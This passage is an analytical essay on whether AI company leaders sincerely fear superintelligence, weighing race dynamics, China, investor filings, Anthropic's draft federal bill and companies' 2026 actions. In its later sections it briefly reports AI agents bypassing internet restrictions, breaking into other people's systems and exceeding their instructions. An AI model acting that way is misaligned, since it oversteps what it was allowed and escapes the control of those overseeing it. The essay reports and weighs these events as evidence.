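Irving adds that slowing down would sacrifice less than people think. He believes businesses have barely begun to use existing models, and that people would keep finding better uses for them even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years. He accepts that stronger models would do more.

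Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risk, SMARTmania reports. The best reply is that he should compare his work with what would happen if he left. Irving argues that companies already have many safety researchers, and that if one left, the others would probably cover some of the work. He says the same person could do more good in a government or a nonprofit, where safety researchers are scarce, but concedes that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Irving has just co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies how to align superintelligence, so he has an interest in where safety researchers work. Most of Nanda's colleagues couldn't give his reason for staying, because an engineer who makes models more capable can't easily claim that her work reduces the risk.

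A few insiders may not share the fear of being replaced. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed AI researchers off the record, told Qureshi about one who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people do, and who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common at the companies, but she says it makes conversations about safety much harder. An agreement between companies would not address the objections of someone who holds it.

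### Those who think slowing down is worse

Other developers don't think the race is much of a problem, or think that trying to fix it would do more harm. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people have "an all or nothing view" of self-improving AI, in which somebody suddenly gets it working. The researcher expected much more gradual progress. If that is right, racing to build AI is more like racing to build a better phone, because a company that is six months ahead stays roughly six months ahead, its rivals can catch up, and governments can correct mistakes as they appear.

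Another frontier researcher opposed fixed limits because AI might cross them and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case "we may be actively harming ourselves" by banning further progress. Several participants thought that enforcing limits would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection is the most troubling because it applies even if the race is dangerous. A government that can see and stop every large training run in the world would have a great deal of power over everyone who uses computers, and people who favour pacing need to explain how they would restrain that government.

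Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, so he has a financial interest in AI development. Tom's Hardware reports that he calls the recent fears a distraction. He says labs whose models prove unsafe would have to shut down and their legal liability would be "incredible". The threat of lawsuits probably makes companies more careful about ordinary harms. But it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what a company could pay, and it is no deterrent against one that nobody would survive to sue over.

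Mark Zuckerberg treats international rivalry as a reason to move faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He would presumably answer the second question in the first table differently for American and Chinese companies.

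Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed argument that racing is the safer choice. He wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, a country needs to be far ahead of its rival to have time to spend on safety at the critical moment.

Aschenbrenner's argument for using a lead to work on safety is reasonable when the lead is large and the delay is small, but much weaker when the delay is large compared with the lead. Irving thinks that training methods that produce a safe system may be 2 to 10 times slower than methods that don't. If the last stage of building superintelligence takes six months at full speed, a safe method that is twice as slow takes a year, so the leader has to be at least six months ahead to finish first. A method that is ten times slower takes five years, so the leader has to be at least four and a half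 years ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that the rival could steal the research or, in the worst case, attack before the leader's advantage became permanent. They also doubt that the Trump administration would choose to use a lead for safety.

### What Chinese developers want

Perhaps the most common argument against slowing down is that China would go ahead anyway. This combines three claims: that Chinese companies want superintelligence, that they could build it fairly soon, and that they would be less careful than American ones. Very little of the evidence about whether Chinese companies want superintelligence comes from Chinese developers.

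In the study by Field and colleagues, participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The professor from China who thought Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money also said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, think such an explosion is impossible or years away. The professor's local knowledge is useful, but it comes from an academic talking about other people's companies. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

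Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the work of other analysts. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they write that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues say that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating deliberately, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

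There is some evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A few days earlier Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had said in a speech that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. This evidence is first-hand, but Alibaba sells computing power for AI, and we can infer little from one executive's speech about what its engineers want, let alone those at DeepSeek or Moonshot. The AI Impacts figures for researchers with first degrees from Asia don't help much, because that group covers a whole continent and probably includes many people who now work in America. Nobody seems to have published a survey or an interview study of staff at the leading Chinese AI companies.

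Chinese companies may keep developing AI even if they are not racing. A company that improves its AI each year to make money would continue while its American competitors paused, and would take the lead if the pause lasted long enough. So the professor's account, if accurate, weakens the case for hurrying more than it strengthens the case for a long halt by American companies alone. A slowdown of a few months would be much less risky if no one in China were rushing to take advantage of it.

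American beliefs about China may also affect what China does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. The same thing happens in the example of Alder and Birch when both chief executives have the assurance order but each wrongly thinks the other has the dilemma order. Both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that this belief was right.

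### Irving's case for stopping alone

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Irving told Reuters this was not enough. According to SMARTmania, he said the companies overestimate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

He was more cautious with 80,000 Hours. He said the right time for everyone to slow down was "now", or really some time ago. When the interviewer asked whether any one company should slow down alone, he replied, "I think that's hard." But he thought agreement among fewer than ten people would be enough, mainly the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He thought a company that slowed down by itself would be taking a stand, which might bring the others much closer to agreeing. He said that none of the chief executives wants to hear this and that they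 will consider only steps everyone takes together, an argument he finds suspiciously "convenient".

Irving's argument depends on what the other executives want. If they have the assurance order, seeing one company slow down gives them the evidence they were waiting for, and they can follow. If they have the dilemma order, it makes the race easier for them to win. Irving doesn't claim to know which order they have, and he also wants governments to push the companies towards slowing down.

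He is probably right that the executives' position is convenient. Reporter.gr notes that Anthropic is preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and that OpenAI needs new money to pay for computing power. Every new capability helps a company justify its next round of funding. An executive who says "we can't stop alone" may mean that a less careful rival would take over, or that the share price would fall. Only the first is an argument about safety. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that runs out of money also loses its researchers and influence, but a company could in principle accept a lower valuation and survive.

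A company can also slow down alone by different amounts. It might refuse to stop for a year but accept a safer training method that delays its next model by two months. Interviewers could learn much more by asking each executive how long a delay the company would accept without any promise from its rivals. An answer of "three months" would be more useful than another statement that the race is dangerous, because outsiders could later check whether the company had kept to it.

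## Testing whether the statements are sincere

Geoffrey Irving thinks it is convenient for executives to say they can't stop alone. Many critics think the warnings about superintelligence are convenient for companies too, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Others believe the warnings are sincere. Some accept this but think the industry attracts and rewards people with such beliefs.

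### Marketing, sincerity or selection

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warnings of extinction are marketing. He thinks insiders who give them are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He adds that this talk distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also thinks such warnings advertise the technology's power. Other critics suspect the warnings are meant to win favourable regulation, since governments might let only a few large companies build AI if they believed it was too dangerous for most companies to handle.

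The best evidence for this view is that the warnings don't seem to have hurt business. Anthropic warned investors of existential risk and still priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, 2026). But investors may have bought the shares despite the warning. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025.

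Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. He supports the first point with the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. That survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are just as worried as insiders, because nobody has asked a representative sample of insiders the same questions. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* supports his last point. It argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing because they encourage politicians to pause data centres and could spoil the companies' share offerings.

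The selection argument is that insiders believe what they say because of who they are and whom they work with. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men building machines no one else can understand, and has done it so well that these men now seem to believe it themselves. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes insiders as a "very, very strange niche community" whose members compare their estimates of doom without any method for working them out. The best evidence comes from insiders, who told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies.

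One company can fit all these descriptions. An engineer may be sincerely afraid, partly because her colleagues are, and her fear may still be useful for the company's marketing.

### How much a warning or a resignation should count

A statement is good evidence of sincerity only if insincere people would be much less likely to make it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The speaker then gives a warning that costs nothing, of a kind that 80% of sincere speakers and 60% of insincere ones would give. The chance that the speaker is sincere becomes

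(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57,

or 57%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Now suppose that the speaker resigns in protest instead, and that 10% of sincere people and 1% of insincere ones would do that. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91,

or 91%. Resigning is rare even among sincere people, but it is ten times rarer among the insincere.

On the same numbers, 90% of sincere people and 99% of insincere people stay in the job, so learning that someone has stayed lowers the chance that they are sincere only from 50% to 48%. Critics who ask why frightened researchers don't quit are therefore relying on weak evidence. Neel Nanda, quoted by Punto Informatico, answers that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he leaves.

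The 91% figure depends on how tempting it is to resign for other reasons. Big Technology points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. If those rewards led 5% of insincere people to resign, rather than 1%, the figure would fall to 67%. Repeating a warning adds little evidence of sincerity, because whatever led an executive to give it in one interview probably led him to give it again in the next nine.

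Punto Informatico thinks the most honest reply on frominside.ai to the suspicion that the statements are marketing comes from Mary Phuong, who advises people to distrust her because Google pays her.

Phuong's advice is a good reason to check what she says, but viewers can't tell from it whether her salary should make them trust her more or less. If Google gains when its staff call AI safe, her warning that AI is dangerous goes against her employer's interest and is more credible. The warning is less credible if Google gains from seeming powerful. Giving the advice carries little risk for her, and an insincere speaker might give it to appear honest.

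### Earlier statements and private ones

One test is whether the speaker gave the warning before having money at stake. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI about ten months later, so he may already have been thinking about starting an AI company, but he had no AI product to sell yet. By November 2023 he had one of the best-known products in the world, and he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. If talk of extinction were mainly a sales technique, we would expect him to have used it more as he had more to sell.

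Some executives with a lot of AI to sell have dismissed the danger all along. When Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he replied "more hysterical". A defender of the marketing view could answer that companies appeal to different customers. The State of AI notes that talk of existential risk has helped distinguish Anthropic from its competitors.

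Altman's post is evidence only of what he believed in 2015, and he may have changed his mind since. The test also can't be applied to many younger researchers, because no one took an interest in their opinions before they joined the industry.

Another test compares what people say in public with what they say privately or anonymously. If the warnings were marketing, insiders should sound more alarmed in public than in private. The evidence suggests otherwise for their views on the danger. The anonymous researchers in the 2025 interviews were seriously worried, and Jacob Coxon gave a second-hand account of frightened executives.

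Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can be more restrained on television than his estimates would suggest. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In September, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, a critic of Anthropic writing as So8res (2026), says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei were using the risk of extinction to advertise his company, he would presumably have said yes.

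Public and private statements about the goal of superintelligence match less well. In late November, Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day give up some of its decision-making power to superintelligent AI (the Axios follow-up appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). Its evidence included a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

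Amodei replied that people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused governing the world with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable, and an old slide may have been a joke. But if the sources are right, some Anthropic staff have a much more radical idea of what superintelligence is for than Amodei defends in public.

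Reassuring statements about AI can be marketing just as easily as frightening ones. Amodei accused some AI executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they promise human control without doing anything different in their products. He named nobody, but Altman had said earlier that month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

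Private remarks usually reach outsiders through someone who chose to repeat them, so they are a selected sample too.

### What Anthropic told its investors

People usually take more care over statements that could get them into legal trouble. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic kept the warning in the prospectus it made public on 26 October. The State of AI says this might matter because Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little risk to itself, whereas its officers and directors have to sign a securities filing.

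The legal danger lies mostly in leaving a risk out, because shareholders have little reason to sue a company for mentioning one that never materialises. An executive who put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand might still let the lawyers include it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

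Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length is a poor measure of how much a company's leaders fear AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent only about 38 pages on risks, although Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at up to 20%.

Some individual sentences are more useful for testing sincerity. The statement "AI could pose existential risks" is almost certainly true, because nearly anything could happen. But Nolan reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization", which is a factual claim about its staff. Anthropic also admits that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company that only wanted to look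 powerful would have had little reason to admit this.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing in nearly the opposite way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

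If he is right, the filing is better evidence about the race than about extinction, because a company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors about its plans. In November Amodei said that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Both statements can be true if Anthropic means to automate most of the work but not all of it. The Straits Times notes that he didn't say what the limits should be.

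Testimony under oath would test sincerity better than a prospectus does, because a witness takes a risk by exaggerating a belief as well as by hiding it.

### Acts that cost something

Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned, which is about as clear a sacrifice as an individual can make. It is harder to tell what a company has given up. On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, said that Anthropic wasn't addressing the central criticism of its draft federal bill. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the company.

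One was the delay of Anthropic's Mythos models. The company had them in February but offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a several-month lead. The delay is a good example of a costly action, but it has other possible explanations. Anthropic might have feared being blamed for crimes committed with the models. It also admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it needed, so it may have struggled to serve everyone anyway.

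Amodei also cited the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser rules. Rivals are visibly profiting from the filters, which makes it easier to believe that Anthropic loses business over them. But this doesn't show that he is sincere about superintelligence, because someone can be terrified of bioweapons and still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

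Anthropic's most expensive decision may have been its refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but the same problem applies, because the principle wasn't about extinction.

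In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly and doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme. He thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

### Rules that would bind the speaker

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should want rules that restrain their own company as well as its rivals. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is evidence against the company's sincerity.

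Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this threshold is too high. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the language mirrors California laws including SB 53. That partly justifies the threshold, but one that works for deciding which dangers a company must report may be too high for deciding when the government can block a model.

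The bill would require AI developers, including Anthropic, to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Anthropic already publishes a lot about its safety work, so some of these duties would require little new work from it. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

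Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks Anthropic's draft AI bill reads like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". Law and policy specialists disagreed about how bad the bill was. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called it "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock, who called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

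Bullock also suggests an innocent explanation for the weak power to shut models down. A president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger power, and Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration all year. Wiblin finds this explanation understandable but insufficient. He argues that if Anthropic was afraid of the White House, it could have left the states' powers alone or let state attorneys general go to the court as well.

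Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's side in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it also limits regulation. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law. Wiblin's objection still seems right, because Cimino explained why a bill might limit the states somewhat but not why only one federal department should be able to ask for a halt.

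The draft doesn't fit very well with the theory that Anthropic wants regulation that favours it, either. A company that wanted the government to shut out its competitors would ask for strong powers to block models, but Anthropic proposed weak ones, which would protect its rivals as much as itself. Fear of government interference explains the draft better.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused all other training in which its most capable models used tools, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share offering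 amid growing safety risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators.

The companies also kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his September essay calling for a slower pace, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Calvin complains about Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. At OpenAI, managers fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings.

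Each of these acts has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Act | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Its agents had already broken into other people's systems, so another incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell |
| Delaying OpenAI's share offering | Poor timing, or a better offer from private investors |
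| Promising to admit evaluators | It costs little and may persuade politicians not to impose stricter rules |
| Launching more models | A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals needs money to keep up with them |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Stopping alone might hand the lead to someone less careful; Amodei says the company needed flexibility |
| Lobbying for the draft bill | Distrust of the Trump administration, or a compromise that could pass |
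| Firing the safety researchers | OpenAI alleges a breach of trust, and the Wall Street Journal links the firings to a leak investigation |

New launches and purchases of computing power are weak evidence of insincerity. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to stay at the frontier and raise standards for the whole industry. Someone who believed in this strategy would buy as many chips as someone who only wanted to get rich.

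Anthropic's dropped pledge is stronger evidence, because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping has become hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as the race was intensifying. Amodei's later statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible deserves less trust as a result. Still, the company may have meant the pledge when it made it, and its leaders may have since changed their minds about what stopping would achieve if other companies continued.

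OpenAI's pauses would be more convincing evidence of sincerity if they had come before its agents attacked anyone. Still, OpenAI stopped a lot of valuable work, and a company that cared only about appearances could probably have stopped less.

Soares sets a higher standard. He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than your rivals, but he thinks anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force them into it. Anthropic's own figures look modest by that standard. Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Safety research may need fewer chips than training does, and one week may not be typical, but the figure is easier to check over time than a chief executive's sincerity.

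People within a company also hold different views. Anthropic's lobbyists may worry mainly about the government and its alignment researchers about extinction, so the draft bill is not evidence that the researchers were lying.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Coxon and Hubinger could pass every test of sincerity and still be wrong about superintelligence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, believed in vitamin C enough to take enormous doses for decades, but clinical trials didn't support his claim that it would help cancer patients live longer. Big Technology warns readers not to mistake the confidence of AI staff for knowledge, since their percentages are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet.

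A financial interest doesn't make a belief false, either. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. If someone proved that Anthropic made billions by warning about extinction, that would be a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it wouldn't show whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

Tests of sincerity also can't settle the argument about selection, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that their colleagues have shaped. To test that argument, researchers could survey new recruits on the day they accept a job at a frontier company and again a year later, along with people who turned down similar offers. If the recruits were already much more worried than the people who declined, the companies would be attracting worried people. If the recruits became more worried only after they arrived, the cause could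 be what they had seen or what their colleagues believed. Comparing staff who had used unreleased models to staff who hadn't would help separate those two causes.
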